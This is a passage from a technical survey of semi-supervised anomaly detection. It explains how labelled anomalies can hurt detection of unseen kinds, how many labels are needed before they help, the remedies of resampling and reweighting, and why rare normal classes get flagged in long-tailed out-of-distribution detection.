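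The correction requires a value for α, which Takahashi and colleagues define as the share of anomalies in the unlabelled data. They set it to 0.1, but that is the share in the whole training set. The unlabelled data has 250 anomalies out of 4,750 examples, so α should be about 0.05. The error probably did little harm, as the corrected Deep SAD was fairly insensitive to α when they varied it. In practice, a developer would have to estimate α. The correction also assumes that the anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data resemble the labelled ones, so it can't properly account for those of an unknown kind.

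On all eight image datasets in the study, the corrected Deep SAD had or tied for the best overall AUROC, which combines known and unknown anomalies. On unknown anomalies alone, methods that used no labels sometimes did better. On retinal scans, the plain autoencoder scored 0.965 and the corrected Deep SAD 0.925. On images of bowel tissue, the isolation forest scored 0.961 and the corrected Deep SAD 0.835. On CIFAR-100, where the normal images showed nature and the unknown anomalies were people, the autoencoder scored 0.665 and the corrected Deep SAD 0.573.

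## What happens when the labelled anomalies are unlike the ones that come later?

Labelled anomalies can make a detector worse at catching the kinds they don't cover, as they did for ABC with the unknown 4s. This happens because training tightens the boundary around the normal data near the labelled examples but can loosen it elsewhere.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which all the known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy patients' readings follow a bell curve centred on 120 and sick patients' readings follow one centred on 160, both with a standard deviation of 10. If there are equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier compares the two densities and rates a reading of 120 as about 3,000 times more likely to be healthy than sick.

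For a reading of 80, the figure is about 26 billion. Such a reading is very rare among healthy patients but far rarer among patients with high blood pressure, so the classifier is more confident that this patient is healthy than it is about an average healthy person. A detector trained only on healthy readings would flag 80 because it is four standard deviations from their mean.

### Relative scoring bias

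Ye and colleagues measure this effect with what they call relative scoring bias. They set each detector's threshold so that both have the same false positive rate, then subtract the first detector's recall from the second's. If only the second detector was trained on labelled anomalies, a negative result means the labels made detection worse.

The calculation is simple when scores follow bell curves. Let normal scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let one kind of anomaly have mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall is

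Φ((μₐ − μ₀ − 1.645σ₀) / σₐ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The 1.645 is there because 95% of the curve lies below that value.

Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whether or not the detector is trained with labels, so the threshold is 1.645 in both cases. Anomaly scores within each group also have a standard deviation of 1. After training with labels, a known group has a mean score of 4 and a recall of 99%. An unseen group's mean falls from 2 to 1, which is still above the normal mean, but its recall drops from 64% to 26%. The relative scoring bias for the unseen group is therefore −38 percentage points.

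The unseen group's recall also depends on the spread of the normal scores. If training on labels halved their standard deviation as well, the threshold would drop to 0.82 and the group's recall would be 57%.

### Tops, shirts and sneakers

Ye and colleagues looked for this bias in three real datasets: clothing pictures from FashionMNIST, satellite measurements of soil, and recordings of mobile-phone radio signals. In each test, one class was normal and another supplied the labelled anomalies. They tested the remaining classes separately.

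They compared Deep SVDD, trained only on normal data, with Deep SAD and another method that uses labels to push anomalies away from a centre. They also compared an autoencoder with two versions that use labels, one of which was ABC. For FashionMNIST, the training data were 6,000 tops and 600 labelled anomalies, either shirts or sneakers. This table shows recall at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over 100 runs:

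| Anomaly | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, shirts | Deep SAD, sneakers | Autoencoder, no labels | ABC, shirts | ABC, sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 12% | 72% | 15% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 19% | 85% | 19% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 15% | 92% | 15% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 70% | 53% | 82% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 59% | 16% | 58% |
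| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 82% | 56% | 100% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 74% | 46% | 100% |

Training on shirts as the labelled anomalies, which look a lot like tops, greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, but Deep SAD then missed most boots, which Deep SVDD had nearly always caught. ABC kept its high recall for boots but lost much of its recall for trousers, sandals and sneakers. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of other footwear and bags and left detection of the remaining classes almost unchanged.

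These changes are hard to see in average recall. With labelled shirts, average recall across the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40% for Deep SAD and from 54% to 57% for ABC.

Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data change the scoring function more. A network presumably has to rely on small details to separate shirts from tops, and it may lose some of the broader features that separate tops from boots. Sneakers are so different from tops that the network can learn to flag them without changing much else.

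The radio data showed a similar pattern. Labelled examples of one narrowband attack, which resembles normal use, raised Deep SAD's recall on another narrowband attack from 2% to 93%, but recall on two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. When the labelled examples came from a wideband attack instead, recall did not fall on any attack, but Deep SAD still caught only 6% of one narrowband attack and 3% of the other.

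Similarity only roughly predicts which classes will become harder to detect. Ye and colleagues measured similarity by the distance between images, which puts dresses and bags equally close to shirts. Yet labelled shirts improved the detection of dresses and worsened the detection of bags. In the soil data, labelled anomalies similar to the normal class improved detection of two unseen soils and worsened it for two others. The autoencoders did so badly on several soils, with or without labels, that this dataset provides little evidence about ABC.

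Labelling more kinds of anomaly helps, but the detector can still miss other kinds. When half the labelled anomalies were shirts and half were sneakers, Deep SAD caught 95% of boots and 92% of sandals. Trousers resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, and Deep SAD caught only 5% of them, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

### How much data does it take to measure the bias?

Recall estimated from a few anomalies is unreliable, and so is the difference between two recalls. Ye and colleagues prove how much validation data is enough to estimate the relative scoring bias to a chosen accuracy, provided that the score distributions are smooth enough. This amount grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples it. When anomalies are rare, it also grows with the inverse square of their share of the data, so it is roughly 100 times larger if anomalies make up 1% of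 the data instead of 10%.

The theorem's guarantee covers difficult cases, so less data may be enough. In a simulation with 10,000 normal validation examples, raising the anomaly share from 1% to 20% roughly halved the variation in the estimate, whereas the theorem's bound would shrink about twentyfold. If the true recall is 50%, an estimate from 100 anomalies has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At an anomaly rate of 1%, finding 100 anomalies takes about 10,000 examples.

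More data won't reveal the problem if it contains only known kinds of anomaly. A developer who trains and validates on shirts will see recall rise from 9% to 71% and have no sign that the detector now misses boots. A partial check is to leave out one known kind at a time, train on the others, and test on the one left out.

### Blue digits

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, found a similar bias in a classifier trained on anomalies of a single colour. They copied the MNIST digits in seven colours and counted red digits and 1s of any colour as normal. A classifier trained to separate normal digits from blue anomalies had an AUROC of 0.75 on all the anomalies. One trained with outlier exposure, using coloured letters as auxiliary outliers, reached 0.98.

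The AUROC of 0.75 probably overstates how well the classifier handled new colours. If blue digits made up a sixth of the test anomalies and the classifier ranked them perfectly, the average for the other five colours would be 0.70.

To see what the classifiers had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to change each anomaly as little as possible until the classifier scored it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turned anomalies red or into 1s, as it should. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the generator produced roughly sensible results for a blue 0 but not for a cyan 5 or a yellow 8. They conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as a sign of an anomaly.

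The comparison favours outlier exposure because its classifier was trained on auxiliary letters in many colours, which covered the kind of variation that mattered. Suitable outliers are harder to collect for machine faults than for coloured digits.

### Random points as anomalies

Lau and colleagues fill the gaps with synthetic anomalies, points drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space. In the blood pressure example, suppose half the anomaly class consists of random readings between 40 and 240. At 80, the anomaly density is now almost 190 times the normal density, so an ideal classifier flags the patient. At 120, the normal density is still about 16 times the anomaly density.

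Synthetic anomalies also make the classifier easier to learn. If normal data and known anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from "normal" to "anomaly" at the border, and no continuous function can match that jump closely. Synthetic anomalies placed at random on both sides of the border smooth out the jump. Lau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the classifier's error then approaches the lowest possible level as the data grow. The guaranteed rate of convergence depends on the smallest of the three samples (normal, known and synthetic), usually the known anomalies, and slows as the number of input dimensions rises.

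They tested the idea on five datasets, adding as many synthetic anomalies as there were real training examples. These are the AUPRs for one of them, a set of network attacks in which only privilege escalation had labels:

| Detector | Denial of service (unknown) | Probing (unknown) | Remote access (unknown) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |
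| Plain classifier | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Plain classifier with synthetic anomalies | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| ABC | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.546 | 0.226 |
| ABC with synthetic anomalies | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.054 |
| Deep SAD | 0.899 | 0.871 | 0.391 | 0.058 |
| Deep SAD with synthetic anomalies | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.520 | 0.018 |

The plain classifier was worse than chance on two unknown attacks, and adding synthetic anomalies largely fixed this. One synthetic anomaly for every thousand real examples was enough to raise the AUPR for denial of service to 0.744. But using 20 times as many synthetic anomalies as real examples cut the AUPR for the known attack to 0.298.

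Across all five datasets, synthetic anomalies helped the plain classifier on 19 of 24 unknown kinds. They helped ABC on 18, but 14 of those were in the MVTec industrial photographs. They helped Deep SAD on only nine. ABC and Deep SAD already give high scores to inputs that don't fit the normal data, so they may gain less from training on random points. Both also did worse with synthetic anomalies on five of the seven known kinds, which Lau and colleagues attribute to the synthetic anomalies diluting the labels.

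More realistic synthetic anomalies aren't always better. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as products or accounts. Their detector, OUTPOST, creates synthetic anomalies by blending known ones and pushing the results further from the normal data. Without these synthetic anomalies, its AUROC was 0.018 higher on Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together, and its AUPR was 0.032 higher on Yelp, a graph with real fraud labels. Each comparison used only five runs, so the evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to assume that synthetic anomalies will help.

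### Separate scores for known and unknown anomalies

Another remedy is to use separate scores for known and unknown kinds of anomaly. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, define open-set supervised anomaly detection, in which a detector trains on a few labelled anomalies and must catch both kinds. They note that an earlier detector trained on labelled anomalies did worse on unseen defects in photographs of tiles than one trained only on normal images.

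The detector DRA has four scoring parts, or "heads", on top of one shared network. One head learns from known anomalies. Another learns from artificial ones, usually made by pasting a patch of a normal image in the wrong place. A third compares an image's features with the average features of a few normal images. The anomaly score is the sum of these three heads' scores minus the score of the fourth, which learns to recognise normal images.

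The heads need different training data because a second head trained on the same high readings would make the same mistake as the blood pressure classifier. *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a different approach, which learns a compact set of prototypes for the varied normal images and uses them to tell normal images from anomalies.

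A simpler option is to keep the normal-only detector, add the one trained on labels, and flag an input if either detector does. In the bell-curve illustration, giving each detector a false positive rate of 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. Recall is then at least 98% on known anomalies and at least 52% on unseen ones. This loses some of the original 64% recall on unseen anomalies but avoids the fall to 26%.

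However, the way the detectors are combined matters. Lau and colleagues tried nine combinations in which a normal-only method first decided whether an input belonged to any of the training classes, and a classifier then separated normal inputs from known anomalies. All nine performed at about chance level.

### Labels from one kind of anomaly

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, compared detectors trained on labels from every kind of anomaly with the same detectors trained on labels from just one. Their data were time series, including pen movements for handwritten letters, heart recordings and brain recordings of seizures. Each kind of anomaly that had labels had ten. These are the AUROCs, with the results for one kind averaged over the different choices of that kind:

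| Detector | Letters, all kinds | Letters, one kind | Heart, all kinds | Heart, one kind | Seizures, all kinds | Seizures, one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 0.878 | 0.755 | 0.625 | 0.555 | 0.686 | 0.671 |
| DRA | 0.887 | 0.727 | 0.633 | 0.562 | 0.725 | 0.577 |
| WSAD-DT | 0.852 | 0.733 | 0.658 | 0.616 | 0.787 | 0.600 |
| IMPACT | 0.920 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.829 | 0.757 |

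Every detector did worse when the labelled anomalies came from one kind than when they came from every kind. Part of the drop may come from having fewer labels in total, since each labelled kind supplied ten. The best of seven detectors trained without labels scored 0.745 on letters, 0.632 on heart recordings and 0.663 on seizures. With labels from one kind, DRA scored below all three figures, and even IMPACT scored slightly below the figure for heart recordings.

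IMPACT, Zhou and colleagues' method, estimates how removing each training example would change the error on validation data. If removing a supposedly normal example would lower the error, IMPACT relabels that example as an anomaly. It also creates artificial anomalies by shifting the features of the least helpful normal examples in the direction that most increases the error, and trains a separate head on them. Zhou and colleagues prefer this to image methods such as flipping, which can turn a heart recording into a pattern that no heart could produce.

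They prove that both steps lower an approximation of the validation error. This doesn't guarantee better detection of unknown anomalies, because the validation data may not resemble them.

### Choosing which version to keep

Even a good remedy can look better in a paper than in use. A network changes throughout training, so someone has to choose which version to keep. Hossain and colleagues point out that papers on graph anomalies typically report the version with the best test score, which no real user could identify. They compared this with choosing the version that did best on validation data containing only known anomalies.

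On Photo, choosing the version of OUTPOST by test score raised its AUROC by 0.079 for all anomalies and by 0.178 for unknown ones alone. The gain was probably larger for unknown anomalies because a version can be good at catching the known kind and bad at catching others. Both gains were much larger than the typical difference between OUTPOST and either of two rival detectors, which was 0.014. The choice of rule also changed which detector came first on two of seven graphs.

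A test set that mixes known and unknown anomalies can also hide failures on the unknown ones. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) avoids this by testing only on normal objects and unseen kinds of defect. Hossain and colleagues couldn't do the same with real fraud, because their three fraud graphs label all fraud as a single class. Choosing by test score added only 0.002 to 0.014 on these graphs, but that result doesn't cover unseen kinds of fraud.

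## How many anomalies does a detector need to see before labels help?

Papers usually report the number of anomalies as a percentage, which can be misleading. A rate of 1% means 10 anomalies in 1,000 examples but 1,000 in 100,000. The capsule networks that Piciarelli and colleagues trained with 1% anomalies had about 60 to learn from, while a new production line might have five.

### Why the number matters more than the rate

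Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. He proved that when anomalies are rare, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of anomalies rather than the size of the whole dataset.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate how far the average reading of faulty machines differs from that of healthy ones, and single readings in each group have a variance of 1. With n₁ faulty and n₀ healthy machines, the variance of the estimate is

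1/n₁ + 1/n₀.

With 50 faulty and 1,000 healthy machines, the sum 1/50 + 1/1,000 is 0.021. Using ten times as many healthy machines lowers the sum only to 0.0201, while doubling the number of faulty ones lowers it to 0.011.

A detector is also hard to test with few anomalies. With five anomalies, measured recall can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. A detector whose true recall is 80% would catch all five about a third of the time, and three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

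Developers often use five-fold cross-validation to make better use of small datasets. They split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. With five anomalies, each part contains just one, and with fewer, at least one part has none.

### From five anomalies to eighty

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, varied the number and the rate separately. They generated artificial data with either two or ten features. The healthy points form three clusters in a row, and the faulty points lie roughly on a sphere around the middle cluster, halfway to the outer two. Because they knew both densities, they could compute the best possible score for any point x:

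log p_faulty(x) − log p_healthy(x).

The clusters overlap, so even this score can't separate them perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.99, and at a false positive rate of 1% it misses 7.4% of faults when there are two features and 15% when there are ten.

They compared 14 detectors on training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 points, with anomaly rates from 0.05% to 20%. Each test set had about 41,000 points, half of them faulty. The detectors fall into three groups:

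- **Six normal-only methods.** These include k-nearest neighbours (kNN) and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Wheat and colleagues removed the anomalies from these methods' training data but used them to choose settings.
- **Four methods that combine labels with a model of normal data.** XGBOD runs several unsupervised detectors, adds their scores to the data as extra features, and trains a classifier on the result. DevNet trains a network to give labelled anomalies scores far above the normal average. The other two are Deep SAD and PReNet, which learns from pairs of examples.
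- **Four ordinary classifiers.** XGBoost and CatBoost build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The fourth is a transformer for tables.

The main comparison kept the anomaly rate at 0.5%, so 1,000 training points included about five anomalies and 10,000 included about 50. These are the ranges that contained 95% of the test AUROCs with ten features:

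| Detector | 5 anomalies in 1,000 | 50 anomalies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.954–0.975 | 0.969–0.974 |
| XGBOD | 0.870–0.963 | 0.967–0.981 |
| Deep SAD | 0.845–0.917 | 0.952–0.967 |
| DevNet | 0.654–0.845 | 0.918–0.947 |

With five anomalies, kNN's worst results were about as good as XGBOD's best. With 50, XGBOD was usually ahead, but only by about 0.01. Almost all of the improvement came from the methods that use labels, because kNN had little room to improve.

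Wheat and colleagues then varied the number of anomalies in training sets of a fixed size. With ten features, a normal-only method was best with up to 30 anomalies, and a method from the second group was best with 40 or more. This was true for training sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 points, even though 40 anomalies make up 4% of the smallest set and 0.4% of the largest. Adding healthy examples rarely made a significant difference.

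With two features, ordinary classifiers, led by SVM and CatBoost, began to do best at 40 or 50 anomalies, apart from one earlier win at 25. The combined methods had no advantage in this setting. Overall, labels seldom helped with fewer than 20 anomalies and began to help at about 30 to 50.

These thresholds are approximate. For each simulation, Wheat and colleagues represented a group by its detector with the highest test AUROC, but a developer couldn't know in advance which detector that would be. This favors groups whose detectors vary a lot.

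*Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback* (2023) gives a similar order of magnitude for real photographs of damaged vegetables. Its deep network, trained on 1,300 normal images, had a recall of 97% with 1,300 damaged images and 95% with 81. Performance was worse with 41 or fewer.

### Choosing a detector with five anomalies

A developer has no test set of 41,000 points and must rely on validation scores. Wheat and colleagues measured how far these were from the test scores. The table gives the test AUROC minus the validation AUROC, again as 95% ranges with ten features:

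| Detector | 5 anomalies in 1,000 | 50 anomalies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | −0.010 to +0.058 | −0.007 to +0.010 |
| kNN | −0.044 to +0.122 | −0.018 to +0.030 |
| XGBOD | −0.120 to +0.154 | −0.021 to +0.023 |
| Deep SAD | −0.132 to +0.055 | −0.024 to +0.022 |
| DevNet | −0.256 to +0.270 | −0.035 to +0.035 |

The best possible score involves no training, so its gap comes only from measuring performance on so few anomalies. The other detectors also vary with their training examples. A DevNet with a validation AUROC of 0.75 could have a test AUROC anywhere from about 0.49 to 1.

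Picking the detector with the highest validation score makes the problem worse. When 14 scores all contain random error, the detector with the highest score was probably lucky. With five anomalies and ten features, the chosen detector's test AUROC ranged from 0.131 below its validation score to 0.015 above it. With two features, the drop could reach 0.476. XGBOD had the best validation score in 14% of the ten-feature simulations but almost never had the best test score. With 50 anomalies, the range narrowed to between 0.022 below the validation score and 0.021 above it.

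The share of missed faults was much less predictable than AUROC. A factory that has seen only five faults therefore has good reason to choose a simple method trained only on normal data in advance, instead of comparing 14 detectors and picking the best.

These results may not apply elsewhere. The data are artificial, with at most ten features, and the test faults come from the same distribution as the training faults. Labels could help much less if they don't represent later anomalies.

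The study also provides little evidence about the deep detectors in this field. It included no autoencoder, ABC or capsule network, and it tuned only the random seed of Deep SAD and DevNet, while it tried 13 neighbourhood sizes for kNN. Deep SVDD, which it did not tune at all, had an AUROC of about 0.5 or less. The shape of the data may partly explain this result, because the faults lie closer to the centre of the healthy data than two of the three healthy clusters do. A score based on distance from a single centre can therefore easily rank the faults as more normal than healthy data.

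### Can one labelled anomaly be enough?

An older benchmark, *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), seems to give a more optimistic answer. It compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets and found that most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with labels for 1% of the anomalies, while most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10%. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 0.756 for semi-supervised methods and 0.608 for classifiers, rising to 0.810 and 0.727 with 5%.

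This 1% is a share of the anomalies, not of the whole dataset, and can be only a few examples. *ICLAD* (2026) lists 239 anomalies for a breast cancer dataset in the collection and 534 for a thyroid dataset. With 70% of the data used for training, 1% is about two labelled anomalies in the first and four in the second. Wheat and colleagues point out that the same percentage gives different numbers of labelled anomalies across the benchmark, and argue that the number is what matters.

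The disagreement comes partly from how the methods without labels were trained and tuned. In ADBench, these methods trained on data that still contained all the anomalies. Wheat and colleagues trained them on only normal data and used labels to tune their settings. Removing the anomalies from the training data also uses labels, and it makes normal-only methods harder to beat.

The number of labels needed also depends on the kind of anomaly. Han and colleagues made artificial versions of their datasets, each with one kind of anomaly. When the anomalies formed tight clusters away from the normal data, methods using a few labels beat the best unsupervised method. When anomalies were scattered across the whole range, deviated only from their immediate neighbours, or combined ordinary feature values in unusual ways, label-based methods usually did worse than the best unsupervised method. On anomalies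 that deviated from their neighbours, XGBOD needed labels for more than half of them to beat LOF, and no other label-based method beat LOF.

Two examples can represent the rest when anomalies are all alike, but each new example reveals little about the others when they are scattered. The faults in Wheat and colleagues' data surround a normal cluster on every side, which may be why dozens of examples were needed.

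The ADBench team has since tested fixed numbers of labels. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, used 47 tabular datasets and treated all unlabelled training examples as normal or unlabelled, depending on the method. These are the average AUPRs:

| Method | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.517 | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.697 |
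| Deep SAD | 0.332 | 0.474 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| XGBOD | 0.385 | 0.580 | 0.657 | 0.723 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.457 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.750 | 0.809 |
| LimiX | 0.515 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.799 | 0.844 |

With a single labelled anomaly, most of these methods beat the median unsupervised method, which scored 0.365. That median is easier to beat than the best unsupervised method on clean data. The last column overstates the number of labels for some datasets, such as one on types of glass, which has only nine anomalies.

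DevNet did best with one label here but poorly in the simulations. Yao and colleagues found that, with all anomalies labelled, it performed best relative to other methods on datasets where a single feature separates the classes well. This may explain its poor simulation results, since no single feature can separate a sphere from the cluster inside it.

On image features from a pretrained network, DevNet scored 0.333 with one labeled anomaly, below the median unsupervised method's 0.360. With five labeled anomalies, its score rose to 0.541. Deep SAD needed ten to reach 0.376.

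LimiX is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many other tables. It takes labelled examples as context and scores new ones without further training. Pretraining may reduce the number of labels a detector needs, but the evidence is mixed when labels are very scarce. Yao and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for such models with one label. The model in *ICLAD*, which works similarly, performed about as well as DevNet and PReNet when 1% of anomalies were labelled, and better than both from 10%. *FlexTab* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for its own anomaly detection model, which performed best at 1% but slightly worse than its competitors when labelling was nearly complete.

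When there are so few labels, their accuracy also matters. Yao and colleagues found that labelling normal examples as anomalies did more damage than labelling anomalies as normal. Many methods allow for some anomalies in their unlabelled data but treat every anomaly label as correct.

### Resampling

Standard remedies for class imbalance are meant to make a classifier give more weight to the rare class. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) tested more than 40 of them on 57 tabular datasets in a benchmark called TILBench.

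Random oversampling copies the anomalies until the two classes are closer in size. The copies add no new information, and a classifier can memorise them. Wang proved that oversampling can make logistic regression estimates less accurate.

SMOTE creates new anomalies instead of copying old ones. It takes an anomaly x, picks another anomaly x′ from among its nearest neighbours, and places a new point at

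x + u(x′ − x),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If x is (2, 0), x′ is (4, 2) and u is 0.5, the new point is (3, 1). This works if the space between anomalies also belongs to anomalies. In Wheat and colleagues' data, the midpoint between two faults on opposite sides of the sphere is the centre of a healthy cluster. With only five faults, even the nearest neighbours may be far apart. Generative models can produce more realistic examples, but Liu and Luo note that they usually need larger training sets, which is exactly what is missing.

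Undersampling discards normal examples, which can have little effect on the variance if enough of them remain. In the machine example, 50 faulty and 10,000 healthy machines give a variance of 0.0201. Keeping only 500 healthy machines raises it to 0.022, but keeping only 50 raises it to 0.04. Wang proved a similar result for logistic regression, where discarding most normal examples does not make the estimates less precise in the limit, as long as normal examples still greatly outnumber the anomalies. A more complicated classifier may need the discarded examples to learn the boundary of the normal data. Some methods choose which normal examples to remove, such as those closest to an anomaly, but this can shift the boundary.

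### Reweighting and ensembles

Reweighting keeps all the data and multiplies the loss on each anomaly by a weight w. If a classifier's true probability of an anomaly is p, ideal training with this weight changes its output to

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If training gives each anomaly a weight of w and each normal example a weight of 1, an ideal classifier's output exceeds 0.5 whenever the true probability of an anomaly, p, exceeds 1/(1 + w). With one anomaly for every 199 normal examples, a weight of 199 balances the classes, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then flags any example whose p is above 0.5%. Lowering the threshold of an ideal unweighted classifier to 0.5% would produce the same decisions.

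With real data, a large weight also gives every anomaly more influence on training, including unusual or mislabelled ones. Wheat and colleagues gave their SVM balanced class weights, yet with five anomalies and ten features its AUROC ranged from 0.355 to 0.922. Focal loss, a related method, reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right with high confidence.

Ensembles combine many classifiers, so they take longer to train than a single one. UnderBagging trains each classifier on a different small sample of normal examples along with a sample of anomalies, then averages their predictions. This uses more of the normal data than undersampling once, but all the classifiers still depend on the same few anomalies. A self-paced ensemble instead selects normal examples according to how hard they are for the current classifiers to classify.

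Liu and Luo compared these remedies with plain XGBoost on the 34 datasets that have two classes. They used the F1 score and the G-mean, which combines performance on the two classes but, unlike F1, doesn't use precision. Both are percentages here:

| Method | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain XGBoost | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Resampling, average | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| Changed weights or losses, average | 68.4 | 82.5 |
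| Ensembles, average | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| XGBoost with class weights | 69.9 | 86.2 |
| Self-paced ensemble | 73.9 | 86.0 |
| UnderBagging | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Resampling improved the average G-mean but not the average F1. UnderBagging had the best G-mean, but its F1 was barely above plain XGBoost's, which suggests that it caught more of the rare class but raised many more false alarms. The self-paced ensemble had the best F1 overall. It also ranked first when Liu and Luo looked only at datasets where the larger class was more than 50 times the size of the smaller one, though only four datasets without missing values met that condition.

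Both scores depend on the threshold, so lowering the threshold of plain XGBoost might have produced some of these gains. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether it would have.

Most of the 34 datasets in TILBench are also only mildly imbalanced. The rare class makes up less than 1% of the data in only two of them, and those two have roughly 490 and 1,300 rare examples. The smallest rare class in any of the datasets has 24 examples, so TILBench doesn't cover a case like a factory with five known faults. Copying or reweighting those five faults would not provide any new ones.

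## Why do detectors mistake rare normal classes for anomalies?

Normal examples can be scarce too. A skin clinic may have thousands of photographs of common moles and only a few dozen of a rare growth that its doctors know well. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses skin cancer screening as an example of why a detector has to tell known rare lesions from unknown ones. Detectors trained on such long-tailed data often flag both as anomalies. Someone who labels a rare class usually wants the network to recognise it, though some users may want it flagged. Wang and colleagues mention a dermatology project that deliberately treated all its rare conditions as outliers.

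### A clear truck looks like a coin toss

Suppose a classifier knows only aeroplanes and trucks, and its training data had 100 times as many aeroplanes. It receives an image whose evidence favours "truck" by 100 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by the class frequencies:

P(truck | x) / P(aeroplane | x) = (100 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 1

The classifier therefore gives "truck" a probability of 50%, instead of the 99% it would have given with equal class sizes. With two classes, the top probability can't go below 50%, so this clear truck gets the highest possible softmax anomaly score.

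If an image of a house number provides no evidence for either class, the odds stay at the training frequencies, so the classifier labels it an aeroplane with 99% confidence. The detector then accepts the house number, which is an anomaly, but flags the truck, which belongs to a rare normal class.

The 50% confidence is correct if trucks are as rare in use as in training. The detector wrongly treats low confidence as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

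In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the normal images three detectors wrongly flagged tended to come from tail classes. The OOD images that the detectors accepted tended to get head-class labels.

Class frequencies are only part of the problem, because a network also learns fewer useful features from a class with few examples. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of a classifier trained with outlier exposure on long-tailed data. The features of horses and ships, which were rare, overlapped heavily with those of OOD images, while the features of aeroplanes, cars and birds stayed separate. After training on balanced data, all the classes were separate from the OOD images.

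According to *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026), distance-based scores are unreliable because the features of tail classes are sparse and lean towards those of head classes. A nearest-neighbour detector can also fail when a class has too few stored examples. If it measures the distance to the 60th closest stored image but has stored only 50 trucks, it has to compare an ordinary truck with an image of something else.

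### How much worse does detection get?

Wang and colleagues set out the problem in 2022. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, in which class sizes shrink in alphabetical order, from 5,000 aeroplanes through about 645 deer to 50 trucks. The test set kept 1,000 images of every class. These are averages over six OOD datasets, with FPR95 as the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images:

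| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | FPR95, balanced | FPR95, long-tailed | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.859 | 0.723 | 52.5% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 14.6% | 34.8% | 73.3% |
| NTOM | 0.969 | 0.929 | 15.0% | 29.0% | 66.4% |

Outlier exposure flagged more than twice as many normal images after long-tailed training. NTOM, which puts all auxiliary outliers into one extra class, lost less detection performance but classified normal images less accurately.

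The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of imbalance. The long-tailed set has about 12,400 images and the balanced one has 50,000, so part of the decline may come from having less data. A balanced set with 1,240 images per class would have separated the two effects.

The balanced test set also gives rare classes a lot of weight. Trucks make up 10% of its normal images but only 0.4% of the training data. If trucks were as rare in use as in training, false alarms on them would barely change the overall false positive rate, though they would still affect truck owners.

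### Correcting for class frequency

Researchers already had remedies for classifiers that neglect tail classes. Reweighting gives rare classes more influence on the loss. A method called τ-norm rescales the final layer's weights, which tend to be larger for head classes. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's training share, πₖ, to its logit during training:

fₖ(x) + log πₖ

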